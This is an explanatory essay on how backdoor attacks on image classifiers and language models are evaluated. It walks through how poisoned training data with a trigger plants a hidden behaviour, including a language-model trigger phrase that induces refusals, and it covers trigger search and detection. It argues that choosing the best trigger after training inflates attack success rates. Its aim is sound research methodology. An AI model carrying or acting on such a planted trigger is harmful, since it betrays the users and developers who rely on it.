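# Fair evaluation of backdoor attacks on neural networks and selection bias in trigger choice

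## What a backdoor experiment measures and when the trigger is chosen

In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with the training of a machine-learning model so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in an image, a phrase in a prompt, or a less obvious feature of the input. Researchers compare these attacks mainly by their attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

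That number depends not only on the trigger but also on the data, the model, random variation in the training run, and how the experimenter chose the trigger. Someone who picks one pattern and tests it once can publish the same figure as someone who tests thirty patterns and reports the best, and the two write-ups may look alike. Judging whether the two figures deserve the same trust requires knowing what happens in a backdoor experiment, and in what order.

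### One attack, step by step

This line of research goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They were worried about outsourced training. Training a large network is expensive, so users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a network that a stranger has trained. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their triggers were a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They later used photographs of traffic signs, with stickers as triggers, including a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

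The simplest example is a white square trigger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested it on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. Their classifiers were simple statistical models, not neural networks, but the procedure is the same and easy to follow.

The experimenter starts by choosing a trigger and a target. Here the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 28 × 28 image, and the target is class 0, which in MNIST means the digit zero. Even this simple trigger involves several decisions. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, describes a trigger by its mask (which pixels it covers), transparency (how strongly it mixes with the image underneath) and pattern (what it looks like). Changing any of these produces a different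 trigger. The white square covers nine pixels, mixes at full strength and is uniformly white.

Khan and Abusaqer then poisoned the training set. They picked images at random from the classes other than 0, stamped the square on them and changed their labels to 0. The poisoning rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the training set, or M/N in the notation of *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Khan and Abusaqer used rates of 5, 10 and 20%; 5% of their 8,000 training images is 400. Papers differ slightly in how they calculate the rate. Gu and colleagues left the original images in place and added stamped copies, so copies equal to 10% of the original set make up only one in eleven images in the enlarged set.

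The experimenter then trains a model, called the victim, on the poisoned data. The corner square appears only with the label 0, so a model that fits this data learns to treat the square as strong evidence for 0, even though nothing in the training procedure refers to the square.

Finally, the experimenter tests the victim twice. The first test uses unaltered test images and measures clean accuracy, the share that the victim classifies correctly. The second uses the same images, except the zeros, with the square stamped on, and measures the ASR. For logistic regression on MNIST at a 5% poisoning rate, Khan and Abusaqer measured a clean accuracy of 90.10%, compared with 90.05% without poisoning, and an ASR of 98.56%. The ASR was between 96.67% and 100% across all their models, poisoning rates and datasets.

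Clean accuracy matters because a user would notice if a backdoor ruined the model. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user tests the delivered network on private data and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. Their digit networks would have passed, because when the attack turned one digit into one other digit, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. Instead of an ASR, they reported the error on stamped images measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. This error was at most 0.09% in these experiments and averaged 0.56% in a harder variant where every digit had to become the next one.

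Experiments on language models follow the same order. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers first fix the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples. They then choose the examples to poison at random, fine-tune the model and measure the result. In one of the paper's illustrations, the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the target behaviour is a refusal to help.

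### What counts as a success

For a classifier, write t for the target class, y for the true class of a test input x, τ(x) for that input with the trigger added, and f for the victim. With # standing for "the number of", the attack success rate is

ASR = #{x : y ≠ t and f(τ(x)) = t} / #{x : y ≠ t}

The condition y ≠ t removes test inputs that belong to the target class. If the victim labels a stamped zero as a zero, the trigger may have done nothing, so counting such images would inflate the ASR. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would appear to have an ASR of 10%, or 50% with two classes. A true ASR of 50% on ten classes would rise to 55%, provided the victim classifies the stamped zeros correctly.

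Papers do not all use this formula, so the same ASR can mean different things in two papers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines ASR over the whole test distribution, with no exclusion. *Diversity Matters* (2026), on the choice of which examples to poison, counts only inputs from outside the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also drops every input that the victim misclassified before the trigger was added. The reasoning is that the attack should get no credit when the victim classifies a 6 as a 0 even without the square. This extra condition hardly matters on MNIST, but it changes the denominator considerably on harder data. An unattacked classifier in *Diversity Matters* gets only about 64% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet right, so the stricter rule would discard more than a third of the test set.

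A language model that writes free text has no true class to exclude. The nearest equivalent is a prompt that the model would have refused anyway, so a careful experimenter compares refusal rates with and without the trigger.

Even with an agreed formula, an ASR comes from a single training run, meaning one complete training of a victim with its own random seed, and it changes when the experiment is repeated. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, remark that attack performance often fluctuates widely between repetitions because most experimenters pick the images to poison at random. *Diversity Matters* gives the mean and the spread over five runs for each setting. A single figure without a spread describes only one victim and can't show how much the result would vary with another.

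### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker can see

A backdoor attacker has to plant a pattern in the training data and present it again at test time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Beyond that minimum, attackers differ in how much of the training they control, and therefore in which results they can see before they commit to a trigger.

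The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. This attacker contributes images or documents to a dataset and waits for someone else to train a model on it. The attacker chooses the trigger before that model exists, so the choice cannot depend on the model's results. If the attacker can later query the deployed model, the responses will show how well the trigger works, but by then the attacker can no longer change the poisoned data.

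The attacker in Gu and colleagues' paper is at the other extreme and runs the whole training process. This attacker may alter the data, change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand, and can test every trained network before delivering one, but has no access to the user's private validation data. Such an attacker could train twenty networks, each with a different trigger, and deliver the best. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings before the training error would converge. They reported this and noted that it was within the attacker's powers.

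Readers can easily lose track of which attacker an experiment assumes. Wu and colleagues list BadNets as a data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker can manipulate only the training data, although the original paper assumed an attacker who controls everything. Both descriptions are defensible, since stamping and relabelling images requires only access to the data. But the two attackers have very different information when they choose a trigger, so a success rate obtained with one attacker's knowledge may not predict how well the other would do.

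Between these extremes, an attacker without access to the victim can prepare the attack on a separate model, called a surrogate. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker trains a surrogate, computes a trigger that pushes it towards the target class, and adds the trigger to a small number of training images that already belong to that class, leaving their labels unchanged. In one version, the surrogate was trained without any of the victim's training data, and the attack still reached an ASR of 85.88% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The best competing attack that left labels unchanged, with an arbitrarily chosen trigger, reached 3.21%. Such an attacker can see as many results on surrogates as the computing budget allows, but none on the victim.

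Muhamed and colleagues study an attacker who cannot look inside the model but can order a complete fine-tuning run, see the success rate, and repeat, up to a fixed number of runs. They use a few hundred runs to decide which examples to poison while holding the trigger fixed, but the same method would also work for choosing a trigger. This attacker sees results from victim models before committing to a choice, and the number of runs measures the effort spent to get those results.

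### When the experimenter chooses the trigger

These limits bind the attacker in the scenario. They do not bind the researcher who plays the attacker's part, who trains the victim, tests it and can look at every number on the way. An experiment can describe an attacker who sees nothing and still rest on a trigger that the researcher picked after seeing everything. For that reason the moment of choice has to be stated separately from the attacker's access. There are four moments at which an experimenter can make it:

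1. Before any training. The experimenter takes a pattern because it is simple, or because an earlier paper used it. Looking at the data is compatible with this, as when Gu and colleagues checked for dark corners; looking at any model's score is not.
2. After trials on a surrogate. The experimenter tries out triggers on stand-in models, as in *Narcissus*, and only then trains the victim.
3. After trials on earlier victims. The experimenter trains and tests several victims with different triggers, picks one trigger, and trains a new victim to obtain the reported result. That new model is a fresh victim: its own results played no part in the choice.
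4. After testing the reported victim. The experimenter picks the trigger by looking at the very scores from which the reported figure comes.

The last case, usually called post hoc selection, is the contested one. The traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues show how close it is to ordinary practice. They trained one network for each of three stickers, to make it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attack succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a picture of a flower. They reported all three figures. Reporting only the bomb's would have been post hoc selection, and with a single network per sticker, nobody could tell how much of the roughly four-point gap between the bomb and the square was due to the sticker and how much to a lucky training run. For the choice to count as one made after trials on earlier victims,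 they would have had to train another network with the bomb and report its score, whatever it was. However, an attacker who controls the whole training process would keep the best network and deliver it, so for that attacker the selected score describes the model the user receives.

The trigger can also be chosen after training when there is only one victim. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) start from a model that already has a backdoor and search for other patterns that activate it. They find patterns that do so reliably, even though they look quite different from the training trigger. The late search is deliberate, since their work concerns defences that neutralise the known trigger but leave the backdoor in place. Choosing a trigger's strength raises a similar difficulty. The *Narcissus* attack magnifies its trigger at test time, and an experimenter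 who tried several magnifications on the reported victim and kept the best would be selecting post hoc, even if the pattern had been fixed much earlier.

There are three main views on how to choose the trigger. The first is that experimenters should fix it in advance, recording the trigger (or the rule that generates it) and the scoring rule before they train any victim whose result they report. The second is that a security test should report the strongest attack that a search can find, along with the search budget, meaning the number of train-and-test runs used to find it, much as Muhamed and colleagues do for the choice of poisoned examples. The third is that the choice should be left to a third party, such as a benchmark that sets the conditions for everyone. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) moved in this direction in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* after observing that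 results were highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup.

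## How picking the best trigger after training inflates the success rate

All three views address a statistical problem that arises even when every measurement is correct. Suppose an experimenter trains ten victims, each with a different trigger, and reports the highest of the ten success rates. That figure is accurate for that one model, but on average it overestimates the success rate of the next model trained with the same trigger. A trigger can finish first because it is a good trigger or because its training run went well, and the luck of one run does not carry over to the next. The selection inflation is the gap between the reported ASR and the trigger's expected ASR on newly trained victims.

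### The parts of a measured success rate

A simple model treats each measured ASR as a sum of four parts:

measured ASR = M + L + R + E

M is the attack method's mean success rate over all the triggers the experimenter might have used and over many training runs. L is the trigger's lasting effect on the success rate. If a bright square is easier to learn than a faint one in every network, the bright square has a positive L.

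R is the effect specific to that trigger in that training run. Much of a training run depends on its random seed. In the language-model experiments of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one seed determines which examples are poisoned, the initial values of the trained weights and the order of the training data. A combination of these that happens to suit one trigger may not suit another.

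E is test-sampling error. The test inputs are a finite sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different share of successes.

L, R and E average zero over many triggers, runs and samples respectively, and in the model they are independent. Training a new victim with the same trigger keeps M and L but draws new values of R and E, so the trigger's expected ASR on new victims is M + L. But the best trigger was chosen for its high L + R + E, so the size of the inflation depends on how much of its lead came from L.

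### The best of ten triggers

Suppose a hypothetical method has a mean ASR of 60%. The lasting effect of its triggers varies with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 6 points, and the run-specific effect varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the two effects are independent and we ignore test-sampling error, the squares of their standard deviations add. Since 36 + 64 = 100, single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 points.

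If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, one trigger tested once has about a 16% chance of showing 70% or more. The chance that ten independent measurements all stay below 70% is about 0.84^10, or 18%, so the best of ten reaches 70% in about four experiments out of five. On average, the highest of the ten lies 1.54 standard deviations, or 15.4 points, above the mean, so the experimenter should expect to report about 75.4%.

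To find what the same trigger will score on a fresh victim, consider all the triggers that measured 10 points above the mean. Some are good triggers and some had good runs. The lasting effect accounts for 36 of the 100 units of variance, so on average 3.6 of those 10 points belong to the trigger and 6.4 to the run. Under the normal approximation, this proportion is the same at every height:

lasting share = var(L) / (var(L) + var(R) + var(E)) = 36/100

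Only that share of the lead carries over to a fresh victim, so the winner's expected ASR there is 60 + 0.36 × 15.4, or about 65.5%, and the inflation is about 10 points. In general, the expected inflation is (1 − lasting share) × c × s, where c is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws and s is the total spread. The table shows this calculation for the invented method.

| Triggers tried | Expected best ASR | Same trigger on a fresh victim | Inflation (points, rounded) |
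|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 65.6% | 62.0% | 4 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 63.0% | 5 |
| 5 | 71.6% | 64.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 75.4% | 65.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 78.7% | 66.7% | 12 |

The search does find better triggers, as the third column shows. After ten tries, the experimenter has a trigger about 5.5 points better than average but reports a gain of 15.4 points. Even two tries noticeably inflate the success rate, and an experimenter who replaces one disappointing pattern may not think of that as a search.

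The normal approximation is only illustrative, because an ASR cannot exceed 100%. With a mean of 90% and the same spread, the formula would give a best of ten of 105.4%. Inflation is limited near the ceiling, because a trigger that truly succeeds 98% of the time can be overstated by at most 2 points. In the middle of the range, inflation can be larger than the table suggests. For example, suppose every trigger is equally good, but a training run learns the backdoor completely 60% of the time and misses it completely otherwise. The best of ten runs will almost certainly show 100%, while a fresh victim has an expected ASR of 60%.

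Real attacks may come close to this when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum that works. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights used to fine-tune a language model). Its first sweep, with one seed per setting, found an ASR of 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. The paper points out that single runs this far apart cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual one with large variation between seeds, so it followed up with a finer sweep using several seeds.

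### The optimizer's curse

The same bias appears whenever people rank options by noisy estimates and take the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) described it for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where a firm might estimate the value of several projects and fund the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The selection causes the shortfall, so checking the individual estimates for bias will not reveal it.

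Their result does not require a normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that is easy to adapt to triggers. The winner is the trigger with the highest measured ASR, and the true best is the trigger with the highest expected ASR on fresh victims. By definition, the winner's measured ASR is at least as high as the true best's, and its expected ASR is no higher. So the winner's measured ASR exceeds its expected ASR by at least as much as the true best's does. For the true best, this excess averages zero because the trigger was not chosen by its measurement. The winner's excess therefore averages zero or more, and it averages zero only if noise never makes a worse trigger win.

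The overstatement shrinks only slowly as the triggers' true success rates move further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced, one standard deviation of the noise apart. Their paper reported that the estimate for the chosen option exceeded its true value by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. With a run-specific spread of 8 points, this corresponds to three triggers with true success rates of 52, 60 and 68%. An experimenter who tests each once will pick the best trigger 73% of the time, and will still overstate the chosen trigger's success rate by about 4.3 points on average.

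Selection inflation comes from the part of the error that differs between candidates. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the better-looking estimate is high three times out of four. If the errors always move together, it is high only half the time and the bias disappears. Something similar happens when an experimenter stamps every trigger on the same test images. An unusually easy set of images raises all ten scores together, which makes every score less reliable but doesn't add to selection inflation, because it favours no trigger over another.

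Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Geneticists need similar corrections because they scan many genetic variants and report those with the strongest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes one method built on Tweedie's formula. For a measurement z with normal error of standard deviation one, the formula estimates the true value as z plus the slope of log p(z), where p is the distribution of all the measurements. If the true values are normally distributed, this gives the same result as multiplying the lead by the lasting share.

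The correction requires the distribution of all the candidates' scores, and a paper that prints only the winner's score withholds it.

### Why a larger test set does not remove the inflation

Test-sampling error is the easiest part of the noise for experimenters to reduce. For an attack success rate (ASR) of p measured on n independent inputs, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). A balanced ten-class test set of 10,000 inputs has 9,000 left after removing the target class, so at an ASR of 60% the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points. With 96 inputs, it is 5 points.

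A larger test set reduces the inflation only a little. Adding these errors to the worked example with 96 inputs raises the total spread to 11.2 points. The best of ten triggers then has a measured success rate of about 77.2% but scores about 65% on a fresh victim, an inflation of about 12 points. With 9,000 inputs the inflation is still just under 10 points, and unlimited test images would hardly change it. The larger test set measures one victim very precisely, but it does not reduce the run-specific spread of 8 points, because that spread comes from differences between victims.

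A narrow confidence interval can therefore mislead. With 9,000 test inputs, the usual 95% interval around 75.4% extends about 0.9 points either way, but the trigger's expected ASR on fresh victims is about 10 points below 75.4%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the test-sampling part separately for language-model leaderboards, using 14 benchmarks on which many models compete for the top score. They repeatedly resampled each benchmark's tasks and re-ranked the models to estimate how much luck inflated the winning score. The estimates ranged from 0.09 percentage points, on a benchmark with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. The other 50-task benchmark had an estimate of 3.07 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.90 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than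 that.

They also checked the bias directly by ranking models on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the top-ranked model's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73. The bias is larger on half a benchmark than on the full set, so 2.38 does not estimate the bias on the published leaderboards.

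Xu and colleagues kept each model's recorded answers fixed. They note that variation from generating new answers must be assessed separately, and that selective reporting can add further bias. In backdoor experiments, their calculation would measure only the inflation due to E and miss R, which is by far the larger source in the worked example.

Repeated training reduces R. Suppose the experimenter trains five victims for each of the ten triggers and chooses the trigger with the highest average. The run-specific variance falls from 64 to 12.8. The best average is about 70.8%, and the chosen trigger's expected ASR on fresh victims is about 67.9%, so the inflation drops to about 3 points. The chosen trigger is also better. This takes fifty training runs instead of ten. If the experimenter then trains new victims with the chosen trigger and reports only their scores, the expected inflation is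 zero, no matter how many triggers the experimenter tried.

How much of this is necessary depends on the attack. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained several attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training data and using five seeds in all. For three attacks, including BadNets, the run hardly mattered: the ASR varied by less than 0.5 points across seeds. Even if the run-specific spread were 0.5 points, picking the best of ten triggers would inflate the result by no more than about 0.8. The 8 points in the worked example are an assumption, and an experimenter has to measure the real figure for each attack. This takes more than one run per trigger, because L and R can't be separated with only one.

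### When one method gets more tries than another

Selection inflation does the most damage when a paper compares methods. Suppose two research groups test the same method under different names, with the mean of 60% and the total standard deviation of 10 points used above. One group tries a single trigger and can expect to report 60%. The other tries 20 triggers and reports the best result. The highest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the second group can expect to report about 78.7%, which makes its method look about 19 points better even though the two methods are identical.

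About 12 of those points would disappear on new victim models. The other 7 are a real gain from a better trigger, but they come from the search rather than the method, and the first group could have obtained them by searching just as long. In practice, the imbalance tends to favor the new attack, because authors usually spend longer adjusting their own attack than the older ones they compare it with, for which they can take a standard trigger from an earlier paper.

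Giving every method the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer, but the best score still depends on how much each method's results vary. If two methods both have a mean success rate of 60%, but one has a total spread of 5 points and the other 10, the best of ten triggers will score about 67.7% for the first and 75.4% for the second. If the extra spread comes from the training runs, the second method scores higher because it is less reliable. Readers can't judge this variation from the search budget alone, which gives only the number of tries.

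Unequal search is the subject of a well-documented dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They showed mathematically that the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than the score of a single submission. In a simulation, a weaker family of models with many private tries ranked above a stronger family with one.

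They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. It must be noise, since the models are identical, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company allowed to publish the higher score would still have gained four places.

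Arena's stronger reply is that the effect is small and temporary. It calculates that 50 private tests would add only about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also said that when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticises Singh and colleagues' simulation for combining real differences between versions with luck in the votes. On this view, only the luck is a bias, because helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. Arena also objects that the size of the simulated gain follows from a variance that Singh and colleagues chose.

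The distinction between real differences and luck is sound, and it also separates L from R and E here. The objection about the chosen variance applies equally to the worked example, where the 10 points follow from assumed spreads of 6 and 8.

Collecting more votes on the same chatbot is like testing the same victim on more inputs, which reduces E but leaves R unchanged. That is enough for a chatbot company, because its customers use the same model that received the votes. It is also enough for an attacker who trains several networks and delivers the best one. But a researcher who claims that a trigger works in general is predicting how models that other people have yet to train will behave, and so needs to test the trigger on newly trained victims.

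### The best trigger for each label in *Red Alarm*

A published scoring rule can also take the maximum after training for reasons other than making the attack look stronger. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) studied pre-trained models such as BERT, a language model that users download and then fine-tune, or train further, for their own task. The attacker tampers with the model before the download without knowing the task, and so has no target label to aim for at that stage. Instead, the attack ties each of six triggers to a fixed internal representation, so that the later layers receive almost the same input for any sentence containing the symbol "⊗", for example.

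The user then adds a new classification layer with random starting weights and fine-tunes the whole model. The label a trigger produces depends on the weights this layer ends up with, so the same symbol may lead one fine-tuned model to classify a review as positive and another to classify it as negative. To score the attack, Zhang and colleagues first gave the fine-tuned model only the trigger as input and took the prediction as that trigger's target label, then measured the ASR for that label in the usual way. With several triggers and changing labels, they used this rule: "We take the best ASR on each label in different seeds."

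The sentence appears to mean that they took the best result among the available triggers within each of the five fine-tuning seeds and then averaged these maxima. It could also mean that they took the best result over the five seeds, which would amount to picking the luckiest training run. But their tables give a mean and a standard deviation over the seeds for each label, and a single maximum over seeds would have neither.

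They have a good reason for not reporting an ordinary average per trigger and label. An average success rate of "⊗" at producing the negative label would mix models in which "⊗" means negative with models in which it means positive. The result would depend on how often the label switched and would be a poor measure of how firmly the trigger controlled the model.

On this reading, the figure describes an attacker who has planted six triggers, can query the finished model, and uses whichever trigger works best for the label they want. This attacker can choose after training because all six triggers are already in the model. Choosing and scoring triggers on the same test inputs still inflates the success rate through sampling error, but the test sets are large enough to keep this inflation small. Zhang and colleagues also plot the ASR of each trigger under each seed for some of their models.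 Most of these values are close to 100%, so choosing the best trigger can add little.

The figure is not the expected ASR of any particular trigger on a newly fine-tuned model. It also does not apply to an attacker who must choose one trigger in advance, for instance by printing it on an object, and cannot query the model. The number of triggers behind each maximum is also unclear, because it changes with the seed. Six triggers might split evenly between two labels in one model and five to one in the next, so a label's score is sometimes the best of five and sometimes the result of a single trigger.

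Even after this selection, results vary widely between runs. For BERT on a sentiment task, the mean ASR for the negative label was 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points over the five seeds. Test-sampling error cannot explain this spread, because it is less than one point if about half of the 1,821 test sentences are positive. For the non-toxic label in a toxicity task, the mean was 91.9% and the standard deviation 16.2 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, at least one of the five must have scored about 66% or lower. Four runs at 100% and one near 60%, for example, would give roughly this mean and standard deviation. A user who fine-tunes the model once could get a result like any of the five, and the attacker cannot know which before querying the model.

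Sometimes no trigger produces the label the attacker wants. When Zhang and colleagues used an image model with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, all six triggers led to the same class on two of the three datasets. Their table has a dash for the class that no trigger produced. An attacker who wanted that class would have had no planted trigger for it, and an average over the remaining entries would omit that failure.

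## The case for fixing triggers before the victim is trained

The simplest way to avoid selection inflation is to choose the trigger before training the victims and report the results, whatever they are. Supporters of fixing triggers in advance would make this a rule and require a written record of the choice. Experimenters who choose the trigger after training can also end up testing a different attacker from the one the paper describes, and they can credit the poisoned data with an effect that the model would have shown without it.

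### An attacker who has to commit first

Someone who poisons a public dataset has to add the trigger before anyone trains on the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) builds this order into its formal definition. The attacker is given a clean training set and a limit on the share of it that may be altered, then chooses which examples to poison and a trigger function, which is a rule for adding the trigger to an example. The definition does not let the attacker choose again after training.

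This commitment matters because the attacker can't count on switching to a better pattern at test time. If they planted a white square and later learn that a yellow one would have worked better, the yellow one may not activate the backdoor. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) studied triggers that have the same appearance and position in every training image, and found the attack vulnerable when the test trigger doesn't match the training one.

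Suppose a researcher trains thirty victim models, each with a different trigger, and reports the best score. The researcher has selected that trigger using results from the victim's training process, which an attacker who only contributes data would not have. The score applies to an attacker who runs the whole training process and can legitimately choose a trigger after seeing the results. A paper that assumes the attacker only supplies data can't justify the selection this way.

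Under this argument, a data poisoner may still train any number of stand-in models, as long as the attacker chooses the triggers before the victim model is trained. The attacker may also plant several triggers and later pick among them by querying the finished model, as the attacker in *Red Alarm* could with six. An evaluation can represent that attacker fairly by recording all six triggers, and the rule for picking one, before the victim is trained.

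### Patterns that work without any poisoning

A researcher who chooses the trigger after training may also search the finished model for patterns that nobody planted. Unpoisoned networks respond to such patterns too. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually computed from a finished model, that makes the model err, and it needs no poisoned data. If the search finds one of these, the pattern's success rate measures a weakness that the attacker did not create.

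Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for trigger-like patterns in 56 normally trained models that others had put online. They found 315, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class, while the planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test samples. Tao and colleagues call these patterns natural backdoors and argue that they are as dangerous as planted ones, which may well be right for the person using the model. But their attacker has the finished model and never alters its training data, so a success rate obtained this way is not evidence about poisoning.

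Language models have similar weaknesses. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, chose one short text string for each of four already trained, unpoisoned models and added it to the questions in nine benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points. They fixed each string before seeing any benchmark score, so picking the best benchmark result cannot have inflated the figure. A measurement can therefore be free of selection inflation and still have nothing to do with a backdoor.

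A found pattern's small size does not show whether it was planted, either. *Universal Soldier* (2023) reports searches for effective patterns on each class of a poisoned digit classifier. For the backdoored class, the search tended to recover features of the trigger, and for the other classes it recovered features of the digit itself. According to the paper, in traffic-sign images and larger datasets, patterns built on such natural features can be about as small as a planted trigger.

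*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* shows how hard the two explanations are to separate in practice. Abad and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in classifiers of small colour images. They first showed unpoisoned models images with the triggers added. They then gave poisoned models images with targeted perturbations, small changes computed separately for each image to push it into a chosen class, here the backdoor's target. They computed these changes without using the planted trigger. The table gives the results, with ranges covering the four kinds of backdoor in one network design, ResNet-18.

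| Dataset (classes) | Planted triggers, unpoisoned models | Targeted perturbations, poisoned models, colour values changed by up to 3% | The same, up to 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | about 10% | 22–99% | 94–100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | about 1% | 7–83% | 82–99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | about 0.5% | 11–92% | 69–98% |

These rates are no better than chance, so the planted triggers have no effect on unpoisoned models. The perturbations look like very strong triggers, but Abad and colleagues warn against reading them that way, because they are optimised only to produce the target class and may do so through "adversarial shortcuts unrelated to the backdoor". A changed picture of a cat might be classified as a dog because the change activates the backdoor or because it adds features that the network uses to recognise dogs, and both count equally towards the success rate.

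They therefore built a second kind of perturbation, which also has to move the network's internal representation in the same direction as the planted trigger does. At the larger size, it reached the target class in 63 to 100% of cases across both network designs. They conclude that these perturbations use the backdoor. In the appendix, they report that the plain perturbations have comparable success and similar alignment with the trigger's direction, which suggests that the plain ones often use the backdoor too.

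This evidence suggests that the perturbations use the backdoor, but Abad and colleagues don't report results for targeted perturbations on unpoisoned models, so readers can't tell how much of the success in the table depended on the poisoning. At one point the paper defines the backdoor region as all internal representations that receive the target label. Unpoisoned models have such representations too, and every successful perturbation lands in the region by definition. The direction test is stricter, but the planted trigger's direction leads towards the target class, so a perturbation that used ordinary features of that class might share part of that direction. The perturbations also differ from image to image, so none of them is yet a single trigger that an attacker could print on a sticker.

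In an earlier study, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed new triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original ones. On one five-class model, their best patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the planted trigger. To check whether such patches would work on any classifier, they applied the same method to unpoisoned ones, where it largely failed. In a small user study, the triggers that participants made succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. A pattern found after training may therefore depend almost entirely on the poisoning, or not at all.

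Finding a string that produces the target output also doesn't prove that the string is the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, and contestants tried to reconstruct them from their target outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target text, but only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers. Random sentences of a similar kind score 0.14 to 0.17. The contest included no unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much the poisoning helped contestants find strings that worked. One team's searches did converge faster when they started from a planted trigger, even one for an unrelated output, which suggests that the poisoning helped somewhat. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan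 Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, treat telling planted triggers from other effective strings as a separate and critical stage of detection.

### The same trigger on an unpoisoned model

The remedy follows from the problem. The experimenter trains a second model in the same way as the victim, but without the poison, and tests the trigger on both:

effect of poisoning = ASR on the poisoned victim − ASR on the unpoisoned model

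Suppose a trigger succeeds on 92% of inputs with the poisoned model and 5% with the unpoisoned one. The poison then accounts for 87 percentage points. If the unpoisoned rate is 80%, the poison accounts for only 12. Papers should report both rates, because the difference alone doesn't show that the poison could have added at most 20 points in the second case.

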